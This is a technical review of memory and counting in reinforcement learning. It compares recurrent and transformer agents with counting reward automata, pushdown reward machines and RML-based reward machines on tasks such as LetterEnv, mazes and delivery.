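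Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, trained several kinds of agent on a version with 104 cards in four categories. A transformer that kept the whole history answered 99.8% of questions correctly, and a GRU about 93%. Their own agent, which attends to at most 32 recent steps and carries a short learned summary of everything earlier, scored 98.9%. Without the summary it scored 68%.

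A linear model could recover all four counts almost perfectly from the summary. When the researchers replaced the agent's summary with one from a different stream of cards, the agent answered with that stream's counts until it next rewrote the summary. These results are good evidence that reward alone can teach an agent to store and use a count.

It's less clear how much of the memory in such agents comes from training. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) froze the recurrent part of the network at its random starting values and trained only the layers around it. On many memory tasks, these agents did about as well as fully trained ones and could recall information from hundreds of steps earlier. A good score on a memory benchmark therefore doesn't show that reward has shaped the memory.

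Counting may be an exception. The paper cites earlier experiments in which agents with frozen networks failed an exact-count task, plausibly because nothing makes a random network give every visit the same weight. In one of the two frozen designs tested in the paper, old inputs always fade, so an early visit would carry less weight than a recent one. But the earlier experiments used A2C, which also failed on parity with a fully trainable GRU, so the algorithm may partly explain the failure.

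### Episodes longer than those in training

None of the CountRecall results from Wang, Xue and colleagues say anything about longer episodes. Every stream had 104 cards, in training and in testing. They did run two other tasks for 4,000 steps, eight times the longest training episode, and the agents' ranking changed completely:

| Agent | CountRecall accuracy | Maze goals, steps 1–500 | Maze goals, steps 3,501–4,000 |
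|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent summary | 98.9% | 25.0 | 26.6 |
| Full-history transformer | 99.8% | 8.4 | 0.8 |
| GRU | 93% | 17.6 | 19.1 |
| *Memo* (adds a new summary every 32 steps) | 95.6% | 19.5 | 1.8 |

(The maze columns show goals reached during repeated attempts at the same maze.)

The transformer was the best at counting cards but the worst in the long maze runs. In those runs, its history grew longer than any in training, whereas the recurrent summary and the GRU's memory stayed the same size. The maze requires the agent to remember how its controls work and where it has been, not to count, so a transformer wouldn't necessarily fail in the same way on a long card stream. But its score at the training length doesn't guarantee that it would count well on longer streams.

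*Memory Gym* (2023) found a similar advantage for recurrent memory. A GRU beat a transformer on all three of the benchmark's endless tasks, which continue for as long as the agent succeeds. But recurrent agents can also fail on episodes longer than those in training. In *Structured State Space Models for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023), GRU agents appeared to have overfitted to the training length, while agents with the state-space model S5 continued to perform well.

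The clearest measurements come from Shchendrigin and colleagues, who trained agents in a maze of ten corridors, each with a new cue that replaces the last one. The corridors had length 10 in training and were then made longer. The LSTM agent's success rate fell below 50% at length 20 and to zero at length 30. Their agent with memory slots still succeeded every time at length 30. The number of cues stayed the same, so the LSTM agent failed only because the cues were further apart, as a leaky counter would on a long walk from A to C.

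Varying the distance during training seems to help. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of the same maze, found that LSTM agents trained on corridors of random length up to 5 had some success at length 10. The LSTM agents also did better on new lengths than GRU agents or simple recurrent networks.

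Part of the problem may be that agents learn to depend on irrelevant history. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, trained agents with seven kinds of memory on games where the current screen showed everything the agent needed. The agents' estimates of future reward still depended on earlier screens. The researchers found that unfamiliar events could therefore disturb an agent's behaviour long afterwards. Such events are more likely in a longer episode.

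Allchin's own test comes closest to a long counting test. After training on strings of up to 32 symbols, PPO agents with a GRU scored 0.75 on average on strings of 65 to 128 symbols with k = 3, with large differences between runs. Transformer agents scored 0.49, about the same as random play. But the remainder is never more than 2, however long the string is, so the test measures whether an agent can remember a small number for longer than in training, not whether it can count higher.

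## Writing the count into a reward automaton

The designer writes the counter into the reward as an automaton, so it needs no training. It counts correctly in episodes of any length, as long as the labelling function marks every event. The designer's main decision is how much memory to give the automaton. If it has too little, it gives the wrong reward in some episodes, while more than the task needs makes it harder to write and check.

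### Choosing the smallest machine that works

One way to decide is to pick an arbitrary moment in an episode and ask what information about the past is needed to compute the rewards that follow.

| Task | What the reward has to remember | Smallest machine |
|---|---|---|
| Visit A an even number of times | Whether the count is odd or even | Finite, 2 states |
| Visit A at least five times, then go to C | The count, up to five | Finite, 6 states |
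| Visit C exactly as often as A | One number with no fixed limit | One counter |
| Make one coffee and one delivery for each item of mail | Two numbers with no fixed limit | Two counters |
| Find a treasure and return by the same route | Every move, in order | One stack |

Any threshold or remainder that the designer fixes in advance needs only a finite reward machine. A threshold of M takes M + 1 states, because all counts of M or more affect the reward in the same way.

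Comparing the visits to A and C requires only one number, the difference between the two counts. In LetterEnv all the visits to A come first, so the difference rises and then falls back to zero. If the agent could alternate between A and C, the difference could also become negative. Counters in these machines can't go below zero, so the designer would add a state to record which letter has more visits.

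A stack returns items in reverse order, which suits a task where an agent has to retrace its steps backwards. It's a standard result that one stack can't check whether the agent has followed the same route twice in the original direction.

### The counting reward automaton

Bester and colleagues define a counting reward automaton with k counters. In its simple form, it consists of:

- a finite set U of working states, with a starting state u₀, and a set F of terminal states;
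- k counters, which hold whole numbers, start at zero and can't go below it;
- a zero test Z(c), which gives a 0 for each counter that is at zero and a 1 for each counter that isn't;
- a transition function δ_u(u, σ, Z(c)), which gives the next state;
- an update function δ_c(u, σ, Z(c)), which gives a whole number, positive or negative, to add to each counter;
- a reward function δ_r(u, σ, Z(c)), which gives the number to pay.

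As in a reward machine, u is the current state and σ is the set of events at this step. The automaton can also make a silent move, a transition that doesn't wait for an event. Its configuration is written ⟨u, c⟩.

None of the three functions depends on a counter's actual value, only on whether it is zero. The automaton therefore can't follow one rule at a count of 3 and another at a count of 4. This is a real restriction, but it is also why a few rules can cover every possible count. The automaton for LetterEnv needs only these:

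| State | Event | Counter | Change to counter | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | A | Any | +1 | u₀ | 0 |
| u₀ | B | Above zero | None | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ | C | Above zero | −1 | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ | None needed | Zero | None | End of episode | 1 |

Everything else, such as a step onto an empty cell or a visit to C before B has appeared, leaves the configuration unchanged. An agent that visits C early therefore loses nothing. A designer who wants to forbid early visits has to add a rule for them.

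Suppose A turns into B on the second visit, so N = 2 and the correct sequence is AABCC:

| Event | Zero test | Change to counter | Configuration afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | ⟨u₀, 0⟩ | |
| A | 0 | +1 | ⟨u₀, 1⟩ | 0 |
| A | 1 | +1 | ⟨u₀, 2⟩ | 0 |
| B | 1 | None | ⟨u₁, 2⟩ | 0 |
| C | 1 | −1 | ⟨u₁, 1⟩ | 0 |
| C | 1 | −1 | ⟨u₁, 0⟩ | 0 |
| Silent move | 0 | None | End of episode | 1 |

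The last row is needed because the zero test uses the counter's value before the update. When the agent reaches C for the second time, the counter is at 1, and the test gives the same result for 1 as for 2 or 20. The automaton has to lower the counter and test it again to identify this visit as the last one. If the designer's code allows only one transition per step of the environment, the reward arrives a step late, after the agent's next action, and an agent whose time runs out on its final visit to C gets nothing.

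The version of the task with a "stop" action avoids this problem because the agent stops after the last update. The designer replaces the silent move with three rules for u₁:

- If the agent stops and the counter is at zero, pay 1 and end the episode.
- If the agent stops and the counter is above zero, pay nothing and end the episode.
- If the agent visits C and the counter is already at zero, pay nothing and end the episode.

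Under these rules, the agent is paid only for exactly N visits to C.

A designer loses nothing by using this kind of automaton instead of a reward machine. Bester and colleagues prove that it can imitate any reward machine, using the same number of states and transitions, by never changing its counters.

### The office task

In the mail-and-coffee task from Bester and colleagues, after the agent collects all the mail and makes one coffee for the owner of each item, it must also deliver both to the employees. It fails at once if it breaks a decoration or gets the number of coffees or deliveries wrong.

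One counter isn't enough here. Suppose it goes up with each item of mail and down with each coffee. When it reaches zero, there are as many coffees as items of mail, but the automaton no longer stores that number, so it can't check the deliveries.

With two counters, the designer can raise both for each item of mail, then lower one for each coffee and the other for each delivery. If the agent collects three items, both counters stand at 3. After three coffees they stand at 0 and 3, and after three deliveries both stand at 0. Bester and colleagues' automaton has three working states, one each for collecting mail, making coffee and delivering.

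In principle, a machine with two counters can carry out any computation that a computer program can. But the proof packs a lot of information into very large numbers, and the treasure task shows how impractical that can be.

### The pushdown reward machine

Varricchione and colleagues replace the counters with a single stack. A stack is a pile of symbols, and the machine can see only the one on top. Their pushdown reward machine differs from a counting reward automaton in three ways:

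- The designer chooses a stack alphabet Γ, the set of symbols that can go on the stack, and a starting symbol Z.
- The transition and reward functions depend on the top symbol instead of a zero test.
- A transition can remove the top symbol and put any string of symbols in its place.

Silent moves are still possible, but if a given state and top symbol allow one, they can't also allow a transition that reads an event. Otherwise the machine could take either, and its behaviour wouldn't be fixed.

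In their maze task, the agent has to find a treasure and then return to its starting point by exactly the same route. While the agent is searching, the machine puts each move on the stack. After the agent finds the treasure, the machine compares each new move with the top symbol. If the move is the opposite of that symbol, the machine removes the symbol, and it gives a reward of 1 if the move brings the agent back to the start. Any other move ends the episode with a reward of −1.

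For example, if the agent goes right, right and up to the treasure, the stack reads up, right, right from top to bottom. The agent then has to go down, left and left. The machine needs only two working states, one for searching and one for returning, however long the route is.

Varricchione and colleagues did the same with counters by giving each direction a value from 0 to 3 and storing the whole route as one number in base 4. The move at step i adds its value times 4^i. But a transition in a counting reward automaton can add only a fixed constant, so the automaton has to add 4 repeatedly. One move can take about 786,000 additions at step 10 and about 825 billion at step 20.

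A better encoding wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose an automaton makes one transition per step and has two counters that change by at most 1 per transition. After ten steps, each counter holds a number from 0 to 10, which gives 121 combinations. Ten moves in four directions can form more than a million routes, so many routes must end in the same configuration, which then can't determine the agent's way back. Adding counters or letting them change by a larger constant only delays this, because the number of combinations grows as a power of the route's length, while the number of routes grows exponentially. An automaton with counters can avoid the collision only by making more and more silent moves at each step.

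A stack can represent one counter. Varricchione and colleagues give a general translation that uses two symbols. A # marks the bottom of the stack, and each □ above it stands for one unit of the count, so the count is zero when # is on top. A single transition can add m to the counter by putting m □ symbols on the stack. Subtracting m takes longer because each transition can remove only one symbol. The translation therefore adds m helper states, which the machine passes through with silent moves. In LetterEnv, the machine adds a □ at each visit to A and removes one at each visit to C.

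A single stack cannot handle the office task, for the same reason that one counter cannot. Checking the coffees against the mail empties the stack, so nothing is left to check the deliveries against. The pushdown reward machine therefore lies between automata with one counter and those with two in expressive power. How the choice between them affects the size of the policy depends on how much of the counter or stack the agent sees.

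### Storing a number and comparing it

Another approach comes from runtime verification, in which software checks a running system's events against a specification. The Runtime Monitoring Language (RML) is a small language for writing these specifications. *Can determinism and compositionality coexist in RML?* (Ancona, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2020) describes the language's meaning as a deterministic rewriting system. After each event, the monitor uses fixed rules to rewrite the specification so that it describes the events that may still follow.

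Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025) turned these monitors into reward machines in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*. The remaining specification takes the place of the machine's state. After each event, the monitor also gives one of four verdicts:

- **True:** the events so far satisfy the specification, and nothing that follows can change that.
- **Currently true:** they satisfy it, but later events could break it.
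- **Currently false:** they don't satisfy it yet, but later events could complete it.
- **False:** no continuation can satisfy it.

The designer assigns a reward to each verdict. In one experiment, the reward was 100 points for "currently true", 0 for "currently false" and −40 for "false".

Their formula for observing A any number of times and then B equally often is:

Main = A⟨1⟩
A⟨n⟩ = a (A⟨n + 1⟩ ∨ B⟨n − 1⟩)
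B⟨n⟩ = if (n > 0) b B⟨n − 1⟩ else b

Here a and b match the events A and B, ∨ means "or", and n is a stored number. For the sequence AABB, the specification changes as follows:

| Event | What remains of the specification |
|---|---|
| Start | A⟨1⟩ |
| A | A⟨2⟩ ∨ B⟨0⟩ |
| A | A⟨3⟩ ∨ B⟨1⟩ |
| B | B⟨0⟩ |
| B | Nothing (verdict: currently true) |

After two visits to A, the agent can visit A again or start visiting B. B⟨1⟩ requires two visits to B, because the "else" branch still requires one when n reaches zero. After N visits to A, the formula therefore requires exactly N visits to B, and one more visit to B would make the verdict false.

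RML's practical advantage over a counting reward automaton is that it can store a value from an event and compare it with other values. In an example from Donnelly and colleagues, an agent that moves north by some distance y must next move south by the same distance. The RML specification stores y at the first move, whereas a reward machine would need a separate state for every combination of direction and distance.

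*RV4Chatbot* (2024), which uses RML to monitor chatbots, notes that the language can express properties that cannot be checked with a single stack. Donnelly and colleagues leave open exactly how expressive their reward machines are, so it is unclear exactly where RML ranks relative to counters and stacks.

### Extensions that don't add a counter

Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, propose machines whose transitions depend on formulas about the raw observation. The machine checks whether the agent's coordinates satisfy a condition, such as x being between 3 and 4, so the designer doesn't have to write a labelling function to detect events like "the agent reached A". But the machine has a finite number of states and no other memory, so the pigeonhole argument still applies. It can use a count only if the observation already includes one, such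 as the number of parcels the agent is carrying.

Zhou and Li had earlier used the same name for a much more powerful machine. Krug and Neider explain that its conditions and rewards can depend on the entire history of the episode, so a condition could count the visits to A by itself. Krug and Neider object that a reward function with access to the entire history wouldn't, in theory, need a machine.

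First-order reward machines, from Ardon and colleagues, can express conditions about whole sets of objects. According to Varricchione and colleagues, this allows richer descriptions of events but doesn't extend the range of tasks the way a stack does.

Tools that write the automaton from a plain-language description also tend to produce finite machines. *RM-VLM* (2026), for example, also grounds the machine in images but defines it by a finite set of states. Bester and colleagues had ChatGPT specify one of their automata, for a task of collecting exactly one item of mail and delivering it. The result was a small finite automaton, so the experiment doesn't show whether a language model can write correct rules for a counter.

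### How the specification grows

The automaton for LetterEnv has the same four rules whether N can reach 3 or 3 million. A finite reward machine has to grow with the largest count, K. For LetterEnv, it needs 2K + 1 working states. For the office task, it needs:

- K + 1 states for the number of items collected;
- K(K − 1)/2 states for being partway through the coffees, since it has to remember both how many coffees remain and how many deliveries will follow;
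- K states for the number of deliveries left.

That comes to (K + 1)(K + 2)/2.

| Largest count | LetterEnv, finite | LetterEnv, one counter | Office, finite | Office, two counters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| 10 | 21 | 2 | 66 | 3 |
| 100 | 201 | 2 | 5,151 | 3 |

(Working states only. All the machines also need terminal states.)

Bester and colleagues give a simpler but more wasteful general construction. It makes one state for every combination of automaton state and counter values. This multiplies the number of states by (Γ + 1)^k, where Γ is now the largest value a counter can reach. For the office task with Γ = 100, the three working states become 30,603, most of which can never occur.

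The finite machine grows fastest for the treasure task, where it would have to distinguish about 1.4 million routes of up to ten moves, although walls would rule many of them out.

Bester and colleagues also compared the cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through the code) of the programs that build the two kinds of machine for the office task. The finite machine's program was much more complex. A designer could probably shorten it by generating the states in a loop, but the loop would have to work out which numbers each state represents and how each event changes them, so the designer would still be writing a counter.

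*Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) describes a numeric reward machine, which lets the designer write a bounded number in compact form. A program then unfolds the compact machine into an ordinary finite one before training. In the paper's delivery example, the agent has to collect every box and bring it to a station, and the number is how many boxes it hasn't collected yet. The compact machine depends only on whether the number has gone down, has reached its goal or has done neither, so it has two working states for any number of boxes.

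The unfolded machine can still be very large. For the agent to learn the best order to collect N boxes, the machine needs a state for each set of boxes the agent might already have. That makes 2^N states, or 1,024 for ten boxes. If only the number of boxes mattered, 11 states would be enough. Levina and colleagues then merge equivalent states and split the task into parts to make learning easier.

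Numeric reward machines suit tasks where the designer knows the quota in advance. They don't suit LetterEnv as it stands, because their numbers can only decrease, and in LetterEnv the visits to A must raise the count before the visits to C lower it.

### Does a threshold need many counters?

Donnelly and colleagues argue that counting reward automata become unwieldy even for a simple threshold. In their example, the agent visits A until it turns into B, then visits B. It must then go to C if it visited A fewer than M times, and to D otherwise. They write that the counting automaton needs M branches, meaning a separate state or counter for each value of the count, because its transitions can check only whether a counter is zero. Their RML formula stays the same size for any M because it compares the count with M directly.

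The premise is right, but the conclusion doesn't seem to follow. The designer can load M into one counter at the start and count down:

1. At the start of the episode, a silent move adds M to the counter.
2. Each visit to A subtracts 1 if the counter is above zero and changes nothing if it is at zero.
3. At B, the automaton moves to the state "expects C" if the counter is above zero and to "expects D" if it is at zero.

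With M = 3, this gives the right answer for every N:

| Visits to A | Counter at B | Next letter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | C |
| 2 | 1 | C |
| 3 | 0 | D |
| 4 or more | 0 | D |

The automaton has four working states and one counter for any M, and changing the threshold means changing one number. A designer can avoid the silent move by adding M − 1 to the counter at the first visit to A instead.

This relies on Bester and colleagues' definition, which lets a transition add any whole number to a counter. If counters could change only by 1 per transition, loading M into a single counter would take a chain of states that grows with M, and Donnelly and colleagues' argument would be much stronger. The countdown also erases the visit count, so if the agent later had to visit C as often as it visited A, the designer would need a second counter to keep that total.

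The task doesn't strictly require a counter. A finite reward machine with M + 3 working states can handle the task for every N, because every count of M or more leads to D.

The RML version is probably still easier to read, since "if n is at least M" is closer to how a person would describe the task. But the printed formula for this task contains a mistake. It sends the agent to C when n is above 2.5 and to D otherwise, which is the reverse of what the text describes. Running the specification on a few short sequences, with N just below and just above the threshold, would reveal the error.

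### Why counting automata failed above three

Donnelly and colleagues also report an experiment in which counting reward automata failed whenever N was above 3, while RML reward machines succeeded up to N = 10, the highest value tested. Out of context, this looks like evidence that the automata can't count past 3.

In this version of LetterEnv, the agent visits A only once, and the cell reports a number N. The agent must then visit B, visit C, and finally visit D N times. The automaton had the events "A reported 1", "A reported 2" and "A reported 3", but none for higher numbers, so it had no rule to apply when the cell reported 4.

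They acknowledge this and say they chose the limit of 3 arbitrarily. With seven more events, each adding its own number to the counter, the automaton could have represented all the tasks in the experiment. The result therefore doesn't show a limitation of the counter, which could have held any of these numbers.

The two formalisms handle input differently. A counting reward automaton has a finite list of possible events, so the designer has to write a rule for each number that an event might carry. An RML specification can accept a number as a variable and store it. This difference could matter a lot for a robot that reads "deliver 37 parcels" from an order form, but it doesn't matter in the original LetterEnv, where each visit to A is the same event and the automaton adds 1 every time.

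### If every episode ends, why not use a big finite machine?

Since the time limit on an episode also limits the count, a designer might reasonably ask what the counter is for.

Bester and colleagues prove that, for any counting reward automaton and any maximum episode length, they can construct a finite machine that gives the same rewards. They also prove that the best-known method for speeding up training with a reward machine works equally well with either, so the counter doesn't by itself make learning faster. In their later experiments, N in LetterEnv and the amount of mail in the office were both between 1 and 3. The finite machines for those tasks need only seven and ten working states.

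A finite machine is probably the better choice when the limit is small and unlikely to change. It works with existing software for reward machines and is easier to verify automatically, since some questions about machines with two counters are undecidable.

With a counter, a person can write and understand the rules. The configuration ⟨u₁, 3⟩ means that the agent has seen B and still has to visit C three times. In a generated finite machine, the same situation might be state 148 of 201, and a reader would need the program that numbered the states to interpret it. The argument about finite episodes would also apply to ordinary software. Every computer has finite memory, so a programmer could in theory replace any addition with a table of all possible sums, but the addition is easier to check.

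The difference matters more when the limit is too low. A finite machine for up to ten visits needs a rule for the eleventh. If it stays in the state for ten, it will reward the agent for ten visits to C when the task required eleven, and the reward will look normal in the log. The designer could make the machine report an error instead, but would have to remember to do so. A counter stored as a signed 64-bit integer also has a limit, at about nine quintillion visits.

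## Training a policy that reads the automaton's counter

After writing the automaton, the designer still has to decide how much of it the agent can see. In set-up (c), the agent receives the automaton's configuration along with its usual observation of the environment. The configuration includes the number of visits to C the agent still has to make, so the agent only has to learn how to act on that number, not remember it.

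### The joined state

Bester and colleagues join the environment state s, the automaton state u and the counter values c into a single state (s, u, c). The automaton's rules use only u, the events of the current step and whether each counter is zero. This makes the reward Markov again, because nothing earlier in the episode affects it once the agent knows the joined state. For example, stopping on C earns 1 in the state (C, u₁, 0) and nothing in (C, u₁, 2), but an agent that saw only the grid couldn't tell these two states apart.

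Any algorithm for Markov decision processes therefore works, but the state space is larger. A counter can't exceed the maximum length of an episode times the largest amount that one transition can add. If episodes last at most 100 steps and each step adds at most 1, a counter has 101 possible values. For a grid with 25 cells and an automaton with three working states, this gives:

| What the agent reads | Joined states | Table entries with five actions |
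|---|---|---|
| Position only | 25 | 125 |
| Position and automaton state | 75 | 375 |
| The same, and whether one counter is zero | 150 | 750 |
| The same, and the value of one counter | 7,575 | 37,875 |
| The same, and the values of two counters | 765,075 | 3,825,375 |

(The five actions are the four moves and "stop".)

Many of these states never occur. In the office task, an agent would use only about a sixth of the largest table.

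Most of the experiments below use Q-learning, which fills such a table with estimates of Q, the best expected return after each action in each state. After every step, it moves one entry a fraction of the way towards

r + γ max Q(s′, u′, c′, a′),

the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The estimates converge to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. But in LetterEnv the agent rarely meets a large count, so ordinary Q-learning would take a very long time to fill in that part of the table.

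### Updating every count from one real step

For finite reward machines, Toro Icarte and colleagues give the learning algorithm one experience per machine state for each step the agent takes, instead of one in total. This is possible because the designer has the machine, so a program can compute the reward the same step would have earned in any other machine state.

Bester and colleagues extended this to counters and call the result counterfactual Q-learning. After each step:

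1. The labelling function returns the events of the real step from s to s′.
2. For every combination of automaton state and counter values, the program looks up the reward and the next configuration.
3. Q-learning updates the table entry for each combination.
4. The real automaton makes its one real transition.

Take LetterEnv with the "stop" action, where the automaton has two working states and the count runs from 0 to 100. Suppose the agent stands on C, still owes two visits, and stops by mistake. The program makes 202 updates from this one step:

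| Configuration | Reward for stopping | Number of updates |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨u₁, 2⟩, the real one | 0 | 1 |
| ⟨u₁, 0⟩ | 1 | 1 |
| ⟨u₁, c⟩ for every other count c | 0 | 99 |
| ⟨u₀, c⟩ for every count c | 0 | 101 |

The agent failed, but its table now contains the fact that stopping would have earned a point if it had owed nothing. (The loop has to include a count of 0 for this to work, although the printed algorithm starts it at 1.)

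Later steps spread this value to higher counts. When the agent next steps onto C, the entry for owing one visit goes up, because that step would have led to ⟨u₁, 0⟩. If the agent then steps off C and back on, the entry for owing two visits goes up, and each further return raises the entry for the next count. This happens even if the agent doesn't owe those visits, so walking on and off C before B has appeared would still fill in the table for counts that have never come up in training.

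Bester and colleagues prove that counterfactual Q-learning converges to an optimal policy under the same conditions as ordinary Q-learning. The proof assumes that the next environment state depends only on the current one and the action, not on the configuration. This assumption can fail if the agent doesn't observe the full state. In LetterEnv, the agent sees only the letter on its own cell, and the automaton is in u₁ only after A has turned into B. When the agent steps onto A with the automaton in u₀, the method therefore also generates an imaginary experience in which the automaton is in u₁ and the cell still has an A, which can't happen. This does no real harm here, because A and B no longer affect the reward in u₁. In a task where they did affect it, the table could end up with wrong values.

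The number of updates also grows with the number of configurations. With the office automaton and counts up to 100, a program would make 30,603 updates per step. Bester and colleagues suggest looping only over counter values that have already occurred. Varricchione and colleagues do the same for pushdown reward machines, which can have too many possible stack contents to list. This saves a lot of computation, but the table stays empty for counts above the highest one in training.

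Counterfactual updates need an off-policy algorithm, meaning one that can learn from experiences the current policy didn't produce. Q-learning is off-policy, and so is DQN, which replaces Q-learning's table with a neural network. PPO is on-policy, so it can't use counterfactual updates.

### Counts the agent has never seen

A counter in the reward is correct at any count, but a policy that reads it may not be. If the policy's table has entries only for counts up to 100, the agent has nothing to look up at 101. If training updated only the entries for counts up to 3, the entries for 4 still have their starting values, so the agent's choice there is arbitrary.

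A neural network gives an output for any count, but the output can be wrong. Donnelly and colleagues discuss two ways of entering a count into a network. One is to use a separate input for each possible value, which is 1 when the count has that value and 0 otherwise. If training only includes counts up to 3, the input for 4 is always 0, so the network doesn't learn what that input means. The other way is to enter the number itself, which they consider better suited to neural networks.

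A network that receives the count as a number can generalize to counts it has not seen, but it may do so wrongly. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the agent is on C with c visits still to make. Going back for them takes 2c steps, so the value of leaving C is 0.99^(2c), while the value of stopping is 0. For counts of 1, 2 and 3, the value of leaving is 0.980, 0.961 and 0.941, which is almost a straight line. A network that continued this line would estimate a negative value for leaving once the count reached 52, so the agent would stop with 52 visits still to make, even though the correct value of leaving is 0.35.

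Bester and colleagues trained networks with DQN on the task of collecting one item of mail and delivering it. That task never changes a counter, so their result doesn't show how well a network reads one.

If the event detectors are unreliable, the configuration may be wrong. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) trains policies with PPO partly because a network can take a probability for each machine state as input without rounding. That paper uses finite machines. With a counter, the agent would need a probability for every possible count.

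In LetterEnv, the designer can avoid the problem of large numbers by hiding the number and showing the agent only whether the counter is zero. The correct policy then has three rules:

- In u₀, keep stepping onto the cell marked A until it has turned into B.
- In u₁ with the counter above zero, go to C, or step off it and back on.
- In u₁ with the counter at zero, stop.

These rules are correct for every N, given enough time. An agent that learned them with N no higher than 3 would also succeed at N = 30, because it would never receive an input it hadn't seen in training.

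The joined state is no longer Markov for this agent, since (C, u₁, "above zero") covers many different counts. With the coin-flip rule, each further visit to C brings the counter to zero with probability one half, so the end of the task looks random to the agent. With γ = 0.99, it would learn that leaving C is worth about 0.96. If N is 30 and the agent has just made its first visit, the true value is 0.56. The estimate is far too high, but leaving is still better than stopping, so the agent chooses correctly.

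This works only because the best action doesn't depend on how many visits remain. If each step subtracted 0.1 points, the agent would need that number to decide whether to continue. An agent with four visits left should finish, since it would lose 0.8 points and earn 1, but one with six left would lose 1.2 points and should give up at once.

### Reading only the top of the stack

Varricchione and colleagues offer the same choice for stacks. A top-k policy reads the environment state, the machine state and only the top k symbols of the stack. When the stack represents a single counter, a top-1 policy's only information about the count is whether it is zero.

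The savings are much larger when the stack holds more than one kind of symbol. In the treasure maze, where the agent has to return by the route it came, a stack of up to ten moves can hold about 1.4 million sequences. A top-1 policy has to distinguish only five cases: an empty stack, or one of four directions on top. It loses nothing, because the top symbol determines the next move home.

Varricchione and colleagues check whether the best top-k policy does as well as the best policy that reads the whole stack. They limit the height of the stack, calculate the value of every joined state, and group the states that look the same to a top-k policy. The two policies do equally well if all the states within each group have the same value and the same best actions.

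The requirement of equal values is stricter than necessary. With discounting, a LetterEnv state with one visit still owed has a higher value than a state with ten, so the check would reject a top-1 policy even though its actions are optimal. The same happens in the maze, where a longer way home lowers the value. The states in a group only need to share a best action, so a designer who uses the check should probably test for that instead.

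Some tasks need more of the stack. In one of their examples, an agent has to clean a list of rooms with different supplies. If it sees only the next room, it has to go back to the storage room each time, whereas an agent that sees the whole list can collect everything at once.

Varricchione and colleagues tested such a case in PaintWorld. Each episode starts with one to five paint symbols on the stack, and the agent has to request enough soap to clean that many stains. The agent loses i/(i + 1) points for each request of i units, so it loses 2.5 points if it requests five units one at a time but 0.83 if it requests them together. The best policy is to request exactly the right amount all at once.

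Five agents trained for 500 episodes each. The first could read one symbol, the second two, and so on up to five. The more symbols an agent could read, the better it did, and only the agent that could read all five reached the optimum. One symbol indicates that there is paint but not how much. An agent that reads only one symbol and always requests five units loses 0.83 points per episode, compared with an average of 0.71 for an agent that can read the exact amount.

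All the symbols on this stack are the same, so PaintWorld is a counting task, and it requires knowing more than whether the count is zero. But the count never exceeds five in training or testing.

### Learning LetterEnv

Bester and colleagues tested counterfactual Q-learning on a version of LetterEnv in which the agent has to visit A N times, then B, then C, and then D N times. Over 40 runs, it needed far fewer steps to learn the task than agents with finite reward machines, which also used counterfactual updates. Each finite machine covered only one value of N, so those agents had to learn a separate policy for every value. A single finite machine for the whole range of N would have been a stronger baseline.

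In the office task, the agent with two counters again learned significantly faster than the agents with finite machines, this time over five runs. In the mail task without counting, the two approaches performed about the same, because they are equivalent when the counters never change.

Varricchione and colleagues trained six agents on the original LetterEnv, three with ordinary Q-learning and three with counterfactual updates:

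| What the agent reads | Ordinary Q-learning | With counterfactual updates |
|---|---|---|
| The counter's value | Not learned by the end of training | Learned |
| The whole stack | Not learned by the end of training | Learned, among the fastest |
| The top symbol | Learned | Learned, among the fastest |

A stack of identical symbols contains the same information as a counter, and agents that read either one did about equally badly with ordinary Q-learning. They should succeed eventually, but they have to learn about each count separately. Hiding the count from the agent helped about as much as counterfactual updates on the counter.

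Each periodic evaluation during training consisted of ten test episodes. Under the coin-flip rule, ten episodes seldom include a count above five or six, so the results show how quickly the agents learned short counts but not whether any of them could handle a long one.

### Finding the way back through a maze

In the treasure maze, the type of automaton made a much larger difference. Varricchione and colleagues used three maze sizes and ended an episode when it reached a limit on steps or computing time.

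| What the agent reads | 5 × 5 | 10 × 10 | 20 × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top symbol of the stack | Learned | Learned | Learned |
| Whole stack | Learned | Failed | Failed |
| Counter values | Learned | Failed | Failed |
| Counter values, with counterfactual updates | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Stack, with counterfactual updates | Unclear | Failed | Failed |

(The paper's text says that the agents in the last row failed, but a caption says that they succeeded in the smallest maze.)

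The counting automaton can need billions of additions for a single move, so in the larger mazes the episodes probably ran out of computing time before the agent made progress. The failures there don't rule out that an agent could learn from such a counter given enough time, but the time needed would be impractical.

Counterfactual updates made things worse in the maze, because the program has to loop over every configuration at each step and the number of configurations grows exponentially with the length of the route. Whether the updates help depends on the number of different configurations, which was small in LetterEnv, where they helped more than any other technique.

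In a harder version with several treasures, the agent had to find a safe location, bring each treasure back there by the route it had taken, and then retrace its original route to the exit. The top-1 agent learned this in both a 10 × 10 and a 20 × 20 maze, but the agent that read the whole stack did not learn it in either.

### Training on four deliveries and testing on eight

DeliverWorld comes closest to a test on longer tasks. The agent receives a list of places to visit in order, such as a shopping mall and then a clothing store, and the machine keeps the list on its stack. The 20 × 20 grid can have several places of each type. Both experiments tested the agents on eight deliveries per episode, but the agents trained on eight in one experiment and four in the other.

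Varricchione and colleagues used ordinary Q-learning, counterfactual updates, and a hierarchical method in which one policy chooses the next subtask and others carry it out.

| Training method | Trained and tested on eight | Trained on four, tested on eight |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | Only the top-1 agent succeeded consistently | No agent succeeded, but scores were still rising |
| Counterfactual updates | All agents succeeded | Both agents succeeded, relatively quickly |
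| Hierarchical | The top-1 and top-2 agents succeeded, the whole-stack agent less consistently | Both agents succeeded by the end |

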